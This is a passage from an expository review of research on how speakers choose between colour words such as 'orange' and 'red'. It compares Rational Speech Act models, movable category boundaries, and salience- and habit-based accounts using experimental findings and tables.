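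The applicabilities are harder to separate from rationality. If "orange" and "red" had applicabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for the clear red chip, instead of 0.1 and 0.9, a speaker with rationality 2 would say "orange" with probability 0.69, almost the same as before. A researcher who estimates both applicabilities and rationality from the same choices can't tell a speaker with sharp categories and little concern for the listener from one with blurred categories and more concern. The solution is to measure how well the words fit single chips first, and then hold those values fixed.

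In *Analyzing Speaker Strategy in Referential Communication*, McMahan and Stone (2020) trained a small neural network on about 1.5 million names that volunteers had given to colour patches shown without distractors. The network estimated how applicable each name is to each shade and how readily people use each name (in effect, the inverse of a cost). They then tried to predict 23,801 messages from the colour corpus of Monroe and colleagues, keeping only rounds in which the speaker wrote a single message that matched a name in their list.

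McMahan and Stone first had to repair the RSA formula. The literal listener's choice depends only on how well a word fits the target relative to the distractor, so a word that fits the target very badly still scores highly if it fits the distractor even worse. For instance, a word that fits the target 0.05 and the distractor 0.005 identifies the target with probability 0.91. They added the option that the word applies to none of the chips, which lowers the probability in this example to about 0.05.

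The unrepaired formula does describe some real behaviour. In one round of the corpus, a speaker used "red" for a target to which McMahan and Stone's boundary-moving model assigns "orange" with probability 0.64 and "red" with probability 0.13. "Red" fit the colour loosely, but it was unambiguous in that display. The unrepaired formula gives both words a probability of 0.12. McMahan and Stone concede that the speaker may have thought of the patch as red, and they judge such cases to be comparatively rare.

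McMahan and Stone compared the repaired model with several others. One moves a word's boundary to separate the target from the distractors, which is the idea behind the second account. Another, the "conservative baseline", favours words that fit the target well in their ordinary sense and exclude the distractors. The table gives each model's perplexity on messages held back for testing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely names, so lower is better.

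| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Names the target as if it were alone | 13.28 |
| Moves the boundary of the word | 13.32 |
| RSA with the repair | 12.49 |
| Conservative baseline | 11.84 |
| Mixture of strategies | 11.30 |

The RSA model predicts speakers' words only slightly better than a model that ignores the distractors, and the conservative baseline does better than both. This result counts against this particular RSA formula more than against the first account, because the baseline also uses fixed meanings and a literal listener. Unlike the RSA model, the baseline requires the word to suit the target. Its rationality is also set to 2, whereas McMahan and Stone left the RSA speaker's at 1.

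The mixture model allows different messages to come from different strategies. It assigned a weight of 0.46 to RSA, 0.33 to moving boundaries and 0.19 to a stricter version of the baseline. McMahan and Stone warn that these weights are very sensitive to the few messages that some model gives a very low probability. Counting the messages each model predicted best gives a quite different result. The strict baseline was best for 5,064 of the 8,601 test messages, and RSA was best for 582, plus most of another 518 that the boundary model had ruled out.

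Listeners also had more trouble with the messages that RSA explained best. In close displays, they found the target 76% of the time when RSA was the best model and 97% of the time when the baseline was. Most speakers apparently chose a word that would work whichever theory was right. Those who relied on the listener to work out what they meant risked being misunderstood.

### How deeply people reason

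In the model, the speaker reasons about a literal listener, and the pragmatic listener reasons about that speaker. Experiments with shapes show how often people reach the second step. In the version that Alexandra Mayn and Vera Demberg use, the speaker can send only four messages ("red", "green", "circle" and "triangle"), and the listener knows this. In a simple trial, the message is "red" and the display contains a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle. The listener should pick the square, because there is no message for "square" and a speaker who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle".

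In a complex trial, the display contains a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the speaker says "red". Here the speaker could also have named the shape of either red object. "Triangle" would have identified the red triangle, while "circle" would have left two circles to choose from. The listener should therefore pick the red circle, but only if they assume that the speaker prefers unambiguous messages. If the speaker chose at random among true messages, "red" would be equally likely for both red shapes.

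The next table shows how often people chose the target in three experiments. Franke and Degen's used pictures of monsters and robots. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) and *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) report the two later ones, which used coloured shapes. The last row is calculated from the three formulas above, with rationality 1 and equal priors, for a listener who picks each object with the probability they assign to its being the target.

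| | People | Simple trials | Complex trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Degen | 51 | 77% | 57% |
| Mayn and Demberg | 254 | 72% | 62% |
| Duff and colleagues | 149 | 70% | 59% |
| RSA model | – | 75% | 60% |

The model's averages are very close to the human ones, but they don't describe how most individuals behaved. In Franke and Degen's data, in each type of trial, each person either guessed between the two candidates or chose the target at least three-quarters of the time. Their best model treated about 30% of people as literal listeners, 56% as able to solve only the simple trials, and 14% as full pragmatic listeners. Mayn and Demberg found a more gradual spread. When they divided people into three groups, the shares were 34%, 26% and 40%. They think the earlier pictures made the simple trials too easy for reasons unrelated to pragmatics, which may have enlarged Franke and Degen's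 middle group.

Mayn and Demberg also asked people to explain their choices. Half described correct reasoning on a simple trial, but only 34% did so on a complex one, where 44% said they were guessing. Even people who described the correct reasoning for the complex trial chose the target in only 75% of such trials. People who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning, and on tests of understanding other people's mental states, chose the target more often. Working memory made no detectable difference.

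These games gave people dozens of trials to work out a method. Frank and Goodman's participants had only one. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) question whether those participants reasoned about the speaker at all. In their three experiments, a literal listener with the measured priors predicted people's choices as well as the RSA model did. Duff and colleagues explain that the original correlation was so high because only one in twelve of the game situations required the deeper reasoning. In the others, either the message was unambiguous or the prior alone separated the candidates.

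Goodman and Frank reply that RSA describes what a competent listener computes, not the steps the mind takes, so slow or patchy performance doesn't refute it. But this also means that a listener who picks the right chip by a shortcut counts as a success for the theory.

Duff and colleagues offer a more testable reply, proposing that people start with the easiest way of interpreting a message and try harder only when experience shows that they need to. To test this, they told participants after every trial whether they had been right. They measured persistence separately, by comparing how long each person spent on unsolvable anagrams and on easy ones. More persistent people did better in the reference game. Accuracy on simple trials rose from 63% in the first quarter of the game to 74% in the last, as the proposal predicts. On complex trials it rose only from 56% to 59%, so experience did little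 to bring out the deepest reasoning. Listeners may also judge how much reasoning to expect from a particular speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares children and adults as speakers and concludes that such beliefs affect how people interpret the message.

Most people reason only shallowly about each other's word choices, but that may be enough for choosing between "orange" and "red". The speaker in the first worked example only has to imagine a literal listener. Sikos and colleagues found that people in the speaker's role did choose informative words, although listeners rarely made use of this. In the second worked example, the pragmatic listener gave the target a probability of 0.69. A listener who assumed that the speaker names chips only by how well each word fits would give it 0.66. The two figures are close because even that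 speaker would call the distractor "red" more often than "orange", since "red" fits it better.

People probably do not literally carry out this simpler calculation. In an earlier experiment, Mayn and Demberg told participants that the sender was a simple computer program that chose among true messages, and the participants then took the messages literally. In the later study, those who solved only the simple trials explained that the sender would have used the other message if he or she had meant the other object. This reasoning about intention is enough when a listener hears "orange" and one of the chips would more naturally be called "red". It is not enough when both chips have another name and the listener must judge which of those names would have worked better. Monroe and colleagues illustrate their formulas with a colour display of this kind. "Blue" is true of two chips, but the speaker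 could also have called one of them "teal" and the other "dull", which is also true of the third chip. Even a perfect pragmatic listener with rationality 1 favours the dull blue chip by only 60 to 40.

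## Second account: the boundary of the word moves

On the first account, a chip that is only half orange stays half orange whatever lies beside it. On the second, context can change whether the chip counts as orange. A speaker who calls a borderline chip "the orange one" when it lies beside a red chip draws the line between "orange" and "red" somewhere between the two chips' colours. If the borderline chip lies beside a yellower one instead, the same speaker can draw the line between those two colours and call the borderline chip red, and both descriptions are true when the speaker gives them.

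*Generating and Resolving Vague Color References* (Meo, McMahan and Stone, 2014) illustrates the idea with a photograph of two dogs. One person captioned it as a brown dog and a tan one, and another as a tan dog and a white one. "Tan" refers to the lighter dog in the first caption and the darker dog in the second. Both captions are easy to understand, and neither seems false. A fixed-meaning theorist can say that "tan" fits both dogs moderately well, but somebody who has accepted the first caption would find it odd to hear the darker dog called tan a moment later. This suggests that accepting the caption sets the boundary of "tan", at least for that conversation. Philosophers call this accommodation, in which listeners adjust the standard for a vague word so that what the speaker said is true, provided the adjustment is natural.

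Stephenson (2005), in *Categorization and Vagueness*, argues more radically that an object is red only because someone has categorised it as red, generally in contrast to another colour such as orange. If so, there is no context-free fact about which side of the border a chip is on.

### Listeners who stretch a word

Baumgaertner, Fernández and Stone (2012), in *Towards a Flexible Semantics*, wanted a program that could interpret colour terms from people whose colour vocabulary differs from its own. They first studied how people do this. Nineteen people named a target among four coloured squares without comparing it to the others, and 17 more people then used a selection of those names to pick out the targets. For a brown target with no similar square in the display, speakers said "brown" 72% of the time. With a similar square present, "brown" fell to 40% and "dark brown" rose to 43%.

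The names varied a great deal, but listeners still found the target at least 98% of the time in every condition except one. In that condition, a rare name described a non-basic colour with a similar square present, and listeners succeeded 78% of the time. A program that tied each name to one fixed colour would have identified only 4 of the 29 targets. The researchers' own program did much better by choosing the square nearest to the name's usual colour, as long as no other square was about as near.

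These results show that listeners interpret colour words flexibly, but a literal listener with fixed, graded meanings would also choose the nearest square. The second account needs a boundary that can move and a measure of how far it can go.

### Learning uncertain boundaries from colour names

McMahan and Stone supplied that measure in *A Bayesian Model of Grounded Color Semantics* (2015). They used a survey by Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, in which volunteers typed names for single colour patches. The cleaned data contained about 2.18 million answers and 829 different names, from "green" to "brick red".

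Their model places each name in a space with three dimensions: hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness). Each name has a central box of colours to which it definitely applies. The boundary on each side lies somewhere in a range beyond the box, and the model assigns a probability to each position in that range. The applicability of "orange" to a chip is the probability that the chip falls within the boundaries, which the model calculates by multiplying the probabilities for the three dimensions.

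To learn the boundaries for "yellowish green", for example, the program divides the hue scale into narrow bands and counts how many answers in each band were "yellowish green" and how many were something else. It then tries many positions for the central box and many spreads for the boundaries, favouring those that make the observed counts more probable. It does the same for saturation and value.

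People also say "yellowish green" far more often than "chartreuse", although the two names cover very similar colours. The model therefore gives each name an availability, which is how often people use it when it applies. The probability that a speaker who sees chip *c* will say word *w* is then proportional to

v(w) · A(w, c),

where v(w) is the availability and A(w, c) the applicability.

McMahan and Stone tested the model on the quarter of the answers they had held out. Its perplexity was 13.61, compared with 14.14 for a model that stored a typical colour and a spread for each name, and 14.41 for one that memorised how often each name occurred in each region. The memorising model more often included the colour name the speaker had used among its five best guesses (72% against 70%), so the boxes miss some details. For instance, "greenish" seems to apply around the edge of green but not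 in the middle, which no box can represent.

The survey can't show that people use movable boundaries, because an applicability of 0.5 can reflect either boundaries in different places or a word that fits only moderately well. The two interpretations make different predictions only when a second colour is in view.

### Choosing a word that can be true of one chip only

Meo and colleagues used the learned boundaries to model a speaker who must distinguish a target from one distractor. For each word, their program calculates the probability that the target's colour falls inside the word's boundaries and the distractor's colour falls outside them.

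As an invented example, suppose that the boundary between red and orange is equally likely to lie anywhere between hue 10 and hue 26, that lower hues are redder, and that the target is at 18. "Orange" is true of the target if the boundary is below 18, which has probability 8/16 = 0.5. A distractor at 8 is red wherever the boundary lies, so "orange" separates the two chips with probability 0.5. A distractor at 14 is orange if the boundary is below 14, which has probability 4/16 = 0.25. With this distractor, "orange" separates the chips only if the boundary lies between 14 and 18, which has probability 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

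| Hue of distractor | "Orange" separates the chips | "Red" separates the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 28 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the judgements about the two chips were independent, the figure for the distractor at 14 would be 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The actual figure is lower because the same boundary applies to both chips, and any boundary that makes the chip at 14 orange also makes the target orange.

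The calculation changes when the two chips are on opposite edges of a category. Suppose the target is on the red edge of orange, with applicability 0.5, and the distractor is on the yellow edge, with applicability 0.4. Each chip depends on a different boundary, so the probabilities multiply, and "orange" picks out the target alone with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It could also pick out the distractor alone, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. "Tan" is in the same position between brown and white, which is why it can refer to either dog.

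The program then multiplies each probability by the word's availability to get a score. Suppose "reddish orange" would separate the target from any redder distractor with probability 0.8, but is a quarter as available as "orange". A speaker who chooses between the two in proportion to their scores says "orange" 71% of the time when the distractor is at 8, 56% when it is at 14 and 38% when it is at 16. The model therefore explains why speakers use basic terms when the colours are far apart and longer phrases when they are close, without assuming that speakers reason explicitly about what a listener would do.

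This account also makes a stricter prediction than the Rational Speech Act model. With the same applicabilities and a rationality of 1, an RSA speaker who could say only "orange" or "red" would call the target "red" in a quarter of the displays with a distractor at 8. A speaker who moves the boundary would never call it "red" in those displays, because no boundary makes the target red and the redder chip orange. McMahan and Stone's later comparison of speaker strategies showed that real speakers sometimes do.

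Meo and colleagues tested their program as the listener on the names that Baumgaertner and colleagues had collected. It picked the intended square for 26 of the 29 names in the listening experiment, three more than the earlier program. Two of its three failures were on names missing from its vocabulary, such as "dull salmon pink", and in the third the speaker had apparently described the wrong square. Of the full set of 196 descriptions, it resolved 152 as written and got 8 wrong. Most of the rest were spelling variants or modified forms of names that it would have resolved correctly.

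The program performed well on a small and mostly easy test. We can't tell from this whether people move boundaries, because the researchers did not compare the program with a fixed-meaning listener that used the same learned applicabilities. They also relied only on inspection to judge the words the program produced.

The two accounts differ more clearly in what they predict after the speaker has spoken. On this account, if a listener accepts "orange" for the chip at 18 beside the one at 14, the boundary must lie between them for now. A new chip at 20, which previously had a 0.625 probability of being orange, is now certainly orange, and a chip at 12 certainly isn't. McMahan and Stone propose testing for this kind of carry-over. A repeated word would not establish it, since people may reuse a word just because they remember it.

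### Is "red" like "tall"?

Linguists have approached the same question through grammar, by distinguishing relative adjectives from absolute ones. "Tall" is relative because it has no fixed standard, so a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. "Spotted" is absolute because a single spot is enough, whatever the object is compared with. If "orange" is relative, moving its boundary is a normal part of using the word.

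The philosopher Charles Travis made colour words important in this debate by arguing that the same colour sentence can be true in one context and false in another. His argument challenges the idea that sentences get their truth conditions from the meanings of their parts. Kennedy and McNally (2010) address this challenge in *Color, context, and compositionality* by distinguishing two scales for colour words, one for how much of an object has the colour and one for how close the colour is to a typical example. A leaf can be green all over but too yellowish to be a good green. Since uniform chips are a single colour throughout, only the second scale matters for them.

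Hansen and Chemla (2017) tested these ideas in *Color adjectives, standards, and thresholds* because theorists' intuitions conflicted. In their first experiment, 41 people judged inferences such as the one from "X is redder than Y" to "X is red". This inference fails for "tall", since the taller of two short people need not be tall. People accepted the inference for colour words about as readily as for words like "spotted". But they may have imagined two objects that were both fairly red, and it was unclear from the sentences which of the two scales was meant.

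The second experiment comes closer to a reference game. Forty-two people saw two cartoon aliens and read an instruction such as "Click on the red alien". They could click on either alien or on a button saying "Neither is!" or "Both are!" To test how typical the colour had to be, the experimenters made four versions of the alien for each of four colours. For red, the versions were not red at all, borderline, clearly red, and a best example of red. If "red" works like "tall", people should click on the redder alien in every pair. If its standard is fixed and low, they should click on the borderline alien when the other isn't red, but on "Both are!" when the other is clearly red.

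Of the 42 participants, 22 showed the pattern for a fixed low standard. The other 20 showed no clear pattern, and 16 people answered at least one kind of pair inconsistently. At most three people can have clicked on the better example in every pair, as a fully relative word would require. For "spotted" and "dirty", all 42 showed the fixed pattern.

Even "tall" and "wide" did not fully fit the textbook account. People clicked on the taller or wider alien over 99% of the time when both aliens were large, but often answered "Neither is!" when both were small. Hansen and Chemla suggest that an adjective's standard may be movable only within a certain part of its scale.

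This idea suits colour words well. The model of Meo and colleagues also predicts "Both are!" for two clear reds, because no boundary could exclude either. The important test pairs a borderline red with a clear one. The experimenters chose the borderline colours and used the same ones for everybody, on screens they could not control, so some of the 22 people who answered "Both are!" may have seen the supposedly borderline alien as plainly red. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the view that "red" is as flexible as "tall", but weaker evidence against a boundary that moves within a narrow zone.

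### Shifts that owe nothing to a distractor

Hansen and Chemla note that the scale may change even if the standard on it is fixed. The best red for wine is not the best red for blood. A more familiar case is red hair, which is often a colour that we would call orange or brown on a paint chip. We call it red even when there is no other hair in view to compare it with. Similarly, a face that has turned red may be red only by comparison with its usual colour.

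A fixed-meaning theorist can accept all this by letting the applicability of "red" depend on the kind of object as well as the shade. "Red" would then have one set of values for hair and another for chips, and neither set would change when a distractor changed. "Red hair" is therefore good evidence that context affects what counts as red, but it doesn't show that the other objects in a display affect it.

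Knowing an object's usual colour can also affect what people call an ambiguous shade. Kubat, Mirman and Roy (2009), in *Semantic Context Effects on Color Categorization*, showed 23 people shades halfway between two basic colours and asked which of the two names was better. The shade filled a plain square, an icon of an object with a typical colour, or the printed name of such an object. For shades between yellow and orange, the icons were an ear of corn and a traffic cone, and the words were "schoolbus" and "carrot". People chose the name of the object's typical colour 63% of the time with icons and 64% with words.

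Five of the eight pairs of colours showed the effect, but in the other three, including red and green, people chose the matching colour less than half the time. Such a bias could also arise when people decide between two labels, without any change in what they see or in what the words mean. Kubat and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation. They cite a 2008 study in which Holger Mitterer and Jan Peter de Ruiter found that people use knowledge about objects to recalibrate their colour categories. Kubat and colleagues also describe a study in which people adjusted the colour of a pictured fruit until it looked grey, and overshot in the direction opposite to the fruit's usual colour. This suggests that knowledge can alter the colour people see as well as the word they choose.

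Simultaneous contrast, the tendency of a patch to look less like the colour next to it, can also shift a target's appearance from one side of the boundary between "red" and "orange" to the other, even if the boundary stays fixed. Any test of the second account has to rule out this explanation.

### Asking whether the word is true

The simplest way to separate the first two accounts is to remove the listener. An experimenter can show people a borderline chip beside a red one and ask whether the borderline chip is orange, then replace the red chip with a yellower one and ask again. People's answers should stay the same if context affects only the choice of words, but they should say yes more often beside the red chip if context moves the boundary.

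Hampton, Estes and Simmons, in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization* (2005), ran a test of this kind with blue and purple. They first found each person's borderline shade by showing single patches and asking questions such as "Is this square blue?" People then saw two patches at once and judged their colours. In one experiment they could answer that only the left patch was blue, only the right, both or neither, so nothing forced them to separate the two. Their judgements of one patch still shifted away from the colour of the other, so that a borderline patch was more likely to count as purple when its neighbour was a clear blue.

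Hampton and colleagues also found that the neighbour had this effect only when it was relevant to the category in question. A further experiment showed that perceptual contrast alone did not explain the shift. They fitted two models to the data. One is very close to the second account, in that the line between two categories moves towards the average of the colours in view. In the example above, the line would normally be at 18, where the target is. A distractor at 8 would move it towards 13 and a distractor at 14 would move it towards 16, so in both cases the target would be on the orange side. In the other model, the categories stay fixed, but people can use the difference between the two patches as evidence that they belong in different categories.

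Someone who thinks word meanings are fixed could reply that people who see two patches treat even a plain question as a request to tell the patches apart. That reply is harder to defend when "both" and "neither" are among the answers, but people may still feel that an experimenter who shows two different colours expects two different names.

The wording of a story can also change true-or-false judgements. In *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz cite experiments in which slight changes in context influenced whether people accepted sentences such as "These walls are brown". Ziółkowski suspected that such effects might be larger when the same person judges both versions, and tested several designs with 1,128 people in total. Because the conversation changes in these studies, they are better evidence that truth depends on context in general than that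 a word's boundary moves to exclude a distractor.

Whether people judge a colour word to be true of a shade therefore depends on the neighbouring colours, at least for shades on the border between blue and purple. Hansen and Chemla's results suggest that the neighbouring colours stop mattering once a shade is a clear example of the word. Moving boundaries also explain only part of what speakers say, since McMahan and Stone's boundary-moving model did no better than one that ignored the distractors. To find out how much moving boundaries contribute to the switch between "orange" and "red", an experimenter could show the same people the same chips twice, asking them once to name each chip for a listener and once to judge whether it is orange. If the neighbouring colours changed the names more than the judgements, the difference would be due to how people choose their words.

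## Third account: salience, habit and precedent

On the first two accounts, the speaker compares the target with every distractor, either to judge which chip a listener would pick or to find a boundary that separates the chips. On the third account, speakers often skip this comparison and say what stands out, what usually works, or what they said last time. A speaker who says "orange" beside a clear red may have used the first word that came to mind.

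The best argument for this view is that careful comparison takes effort and often makes no difference. In the far displays of the colour corpus, very short messages nearly always succeeded, and a model by McMahan and Stone that ignored the distractors predicted speakers' words almost as well as their RSA model did. A speaker with good habits could therefore get through most rounds without thinking about the listener. Messages grew longer when a distractor was similar to the target, so speakers must have noticed it, but it may have caught their eye without their checking each chip in turn.

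### Speaking before the scan is complete

Thomas Pechmann found in 1989 that people tend to start describing an object before they have examined the whole scene. According to *The Use of Colour in Reference Production* (Sekicki, Viethen and colleagues, 2014), his speakers began with the feature they could perceive most easily, almost always colour, and only later added the one that set the object apart. People can see a colour at a glance, but they have to compare an object with the others before they can call it small.

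Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm turns a similar idea into a procedure. It checks the target's properties in a fixed order, such as colour before size, keeps each one that excludes at least one remaining distractor, and stops when no distractors remain. Suppose the target is a small red cup and the distractors are a large red cup and a large blue one. "Red" excludes the blue cup, so the algorithm keeps it. "Small" then excludes the other red cup. "The small cup" would have been enough, but the algorithm never goes back to remove a word, so it produces "the small red cup".

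This procedure still checks every distractor for each property it tries. If people did the same, they would take longer to start speaking when there were more distractors. Gatt, Krahmer and colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments in *Reference production as search*. They had reason to doubt it, because people find a single red item among items of a very different colour equally fast however many items there are. Speakers did take longer to begin when there were more distractors or when they needed more properties, but the effect depended on how easy the properties were to discriminate. This suggests that speakers can skip the one-by-one check when the target stands out.

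A reddish orange stands out among blues but not beside a red. Speakers should therefore skip the check mostly in far displays, where either "orange" or "red" would work, and less often where the choice between them matters. Davies and Kreysa found that speakers who looked at the contrasting object before they spoke gave more informative descriptions, but that looking at it was not essential to being clear. The colour corpus contains only the messages speakers sent, so it can't show how much of the display they had taken in when they chose their first word.

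### Colour words that nobody needs

Most of the evidence for the third account comes from experiments on redundant colour words, such as "red" in "the red cup" when there is only one cup. These experiments test whether speakers mention colour, not which colour word they choose. They show what speakers attend to when they describe an object, which is only indirect evidence about the choice between "orange" and "red".

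Speakers are more likely to add a redundant colour word when the objects in a scene vary more. Degen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ruud Koolen, Martijn Goudbeek and Emiel Krahmer found redundant colour words in 27–28% of descriptions when the objects varied a lot, and in 4–10% when they varied little. In *How Distractor Objects Trigger Referential Overspecification* (2016), Koolen, Krahmer and Swerts found that visual clutter in realistic scenes also made redundant colour words more likely. In a second experiment, speakers used them most often when at least one distractor was the same kind of object as the target but a different colour. The distractor's distance from the target had no reliable effect. Koolen and colleagues conclude that speakers treat only some of the objects in view as relevant distractors, contrary to the Incremental Algorithm. But in the colour game, the three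 patches have the same shape and are the same kind of object, so a speaker has little reason to ignore any of them.

What speakers know about an object matters too. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, had people rate how typical various colours were of fruits, vegetables and a few other objects, then showed 43 Dutch speakers displays of six objects. The target was always the only one of its kind, so a noun alone, such as "the tomato", was always enough to identify it. The less typical the colour, the more often speakers mentioned it, with a correlation of −0.86 across the 42 targets. By a computer estimate of visual salience, the oddly coloured objects did not stand out more as images, so their colours were noticeable only to someone who knew what the objects usually look like.

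In a second experiment, 31 speakers described objects to partners who had to find them. The speakers mentioned colour in 75.3% of descriptions of atypically coloured objects and 14.3% of descriptions of typically coloured ones. The effect was larger for simple shapes, which are harder to recognise without their colour. Westerbeek and colleagues argue that speakers were not calculating how informative a colour would be, since the noun alone always identified the target. Chips have no usual colour, so this effect can't influence what people call them.

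### Habits that help the listener

Eye-tracking studies have found that a colour word can help the listener find an object sooner even when the speaker doesn't strictly need it. Paula Rubio-Fernandez has argued that speakers who add such words are being cooperative. *Beyond typicality* (Long and Rubio-Fernandez, 2024) reports that speakers in one of her experiments never said "the yellow triangle" when all the shapes were yellow, but did so 40% of the time when the shapes had different colours.

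English speakers use redundant colour words more often than Spanish speakers, and word order fits this explanation. An English listener hears "white" before "house" and can start looking for white things, whereas the Spanish *la casa blanca* puts the noun first, so listeners may already have found the house by the time they hear the colour. Long and Rubio-Fernandez list work by Sarah Wu and Edward Gibson among the studies that have linked redundant colour words to the position of the adjective.

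Speakers could achieve this without thinking about the listener. Long, Moore and colleagues propose in *Contrast perception as a visual heuristic in the formulation of referential expressions* (2021) that speakers use the contrast they see as a shortcut. If a colour stands out to the speaker, it will probably stand out to the listener.

Some habits, however, do not help with the search. In an earlier experiment by Rubio-Fernandez, speakers said things like "the yellow shirt" about 40% of the time when all the clothes in view were yellow. In a follow-up, Long and Rubio-Fernandez had 323 English speakers describe objects from one of five categories. The four objects in each display were different, so nobody needed to mention colour. Speakers mentioned it more than twice as often for clothes as for toys or cars, and about as rarely for appliances as for fruit. Appliances come in several colours,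 so predictability can't explain why speakers rarely mentioned their colour. Speakers seem to have learned that colour is worth mentioning for some kinds of thing.

Listeners have learned this too. In a second experiment, 90 people read an unfinished instruction such as "Click on the green…" and chose between two pictures. They chose clothes over appliances, such as a green dress over a green hair dryer, more often after a colour word than after a number word. Like the pragmatic listener in the first account, such a listener considers what a speaker would be likely to say about each object, but here the speaker's choice of words can come from habit, with little reasoning.

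### Shades that are hard to tell apart

Speakers might mention colour so often because it is easy to see. Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica tested this in *Perceptual Discriminability Drives Overinformative Reference, But Colour Information is Special* by making colours and materials equally easy or hard for each participant to tell apart. Participants first labelled colours on a 50-step scale from yellow to orange or from blue to green, which identified the shades near each person's border between the two names. They also labelled sounds as "wood" or "metal" on a scale between the two materials.

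They then watched three baseball bats fall, one at a time, and heard each hit the ground. They described the marked bat in writing for an imagined co-worker. Either colour or material was enough to identify it, so mentioning both was redundant. The analysis covered 72 people and 2,785 descriptions. The percentages below, calculated from the fitted regression, show how often a typical participant mentioned both features.

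| | Needed feature hard, redundant one easy | Both easy | Needed feature easy, redundant one hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour needed, material redundant | 25% | 11% | 10% |
| Material needed, colour redundant | 58% | 34% | 31% |

Speakers in both rows added a redundant feature more often when the feature they needed was hard to perceive. But they added colour far more often than material, even though the two were matched for difficulty, so ease of perception can't fully explain the preference for colour. Giles and colleagues point out that colour was visible and material was audible, so speakers may instead prefer what they see to what they hear.

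The top row is the most relevant to borderline chips. When speakers needed a colour near the border between two names, they were about twice as likely to mention the material as well. They may have wanted to include at least one feature that was easy to recognise, or to guard against the co-worker misunderstanding the colour word. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In a game with plain patches there is no material to mention, so a speaker with the same worry has to say more about the colour, as many speakers in the corpus did.

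### Similar colours and the effort of naming them

*Color in Reference Production* addresses the choice between similar hues more directly than most of this work. As described earlier, Viethen, van Vessem, Goudbeek and Krahmer traced most of the effect of similar colours to the difficulty of naming them. They also varied how much the target and distractors differed in size, and found that a more obvious size difference did not make speakers less likely to use colour.

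An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers shows what they mean by difficulty in naming. According to Sekicki and colleagues, Dutch speakers mentioned colour about as often for similar colours with separate basic terms, such as red and pink, as for very different colours, such as red and blue. They mentioned it less for light and dark blue, which need a modified term in Dutch. Greek, by contrast, arguably has a basic word for each, *ghalazio* for light blue and *ble* for dark blue.

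Sekicki and colleagues therefore compared 30 Dutch and 35 Greek speakers. Each display had three geometric figures, and the target differed from the other two in both colour and size, so speakers could identify it by either. The table shows how often they mentioned colour.

| Colours in the display | Dutch | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Very different (such as pink and dark blue) | 51% | 81% |
| Pink and purple | 45% | 76% |
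| Light and dark blue | 47% | 71% |
| Light and dark brown | 40% | 75% |

The two blues were the only pair for which Greek speakers mentioned colour significantly less than for very different colours. If basic terms were all that mattered, they should have mentioned colour as readily for the blues as for pink and purple. In Dutch, the largest drop was for the browns, as expected, but it was not significant at the researchers' strict threshold. Sekicki and colleagues suggest that some of the shades they used were poor examples of their colour names, and that Greek speakers may have hesitated because they could also call light blue *anihto ble*, "light *ble*".

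Speakers may have the same trouble with "orange" and "red". Both are short, familiar basic terms, so by the usual measure the colours are easy to name. But a borderline chip is a poor example of both colours, and either name could plausibly apply. How hard a colour is to name depends on the particular shade as well as on the vocabulary.

Sekicki and colleagues also recorded which colour words people used. After the experiment, they showed participants the colours in pairs and asked them to name each one. Dutch speakers gave the expected name for light blue 97% of the time in this test, but only 50% of the time when they mentioned its colour during the experiment. For dark blue the figures were 97% and 61%. One possible reason is that the blues sometimes appeared beside pink or purple in the experiment, where plain *blauw* was enough. The light and dark browns appeared only beside each other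 in the main displays, and use of their expected names fell less, from 80% to 71% for light brown and from 97% to 77% for dark brown. This would fit speakers dropping "light" or "dark" when the distractors allow it, but the published figures don't separate the names by display. Speakers also had less need for a precise colour word because they usually mentioned size too.

### How reasoning can produce redundant colour words

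Redundant colour words seem to count against the first account, because a speaker who weighs informativeness against effort should not add a word that rules out no further objects. Degen and colleagues reply that such words help if meanings are graded. Suppose the target is a small blue pin, next to a big blue pin and a big red one. If a word is either true or false of an object, "small" identifies the target with certainty and "blue" adds only effort.

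Suppose, with invented numbers, that "small" fits a small pin to degree 0.8 and a big one to degree 0.2, since people may disagree about what counts as small. Suppose also that "blue" fits a blue pin to degree 0.95 and a red one to degree 0.05, and that the fit of "small blue" is the product of the two values. A literal listener who hears "small" picks the target with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67. With "small blue", the probability rises to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.19 + 0.01) = 0.79. A speaker will add "blue" if this gain is worth the effort of another word.

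The same values explain why speakers add redundant colours more often than redundant sizes. If the distractors are a small red pin and a big red one, "blue" alone already gives the listener a 0.90 probability of picking the target, so adding "small" raises it only to 0.94.

They also explain why variety matters. With four big distractors, "small" alone gives the target a probability of 0.5. Adding "blue" doesn't change that if all four are blue like the target, but raises it to 0.95 if all four are red. Atypical colours work similarly, because "banana" fits a blue banana less well than a yellow one, and "blue" makes up for the noun's poor fit.

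Degen and colleagues tested the model on data from interactive online reference games. They report that it accounts for the difference between colour and size, the effects of variety and typicality, and people's choice between words such as "dog" and "dalmatian". The model has free parameters for how much the speaker cares about being informative and about saving effort, so its match to the exact rates is less impressive than its ability to explain such a wide range of patterns with one mechanism, graded meanings.

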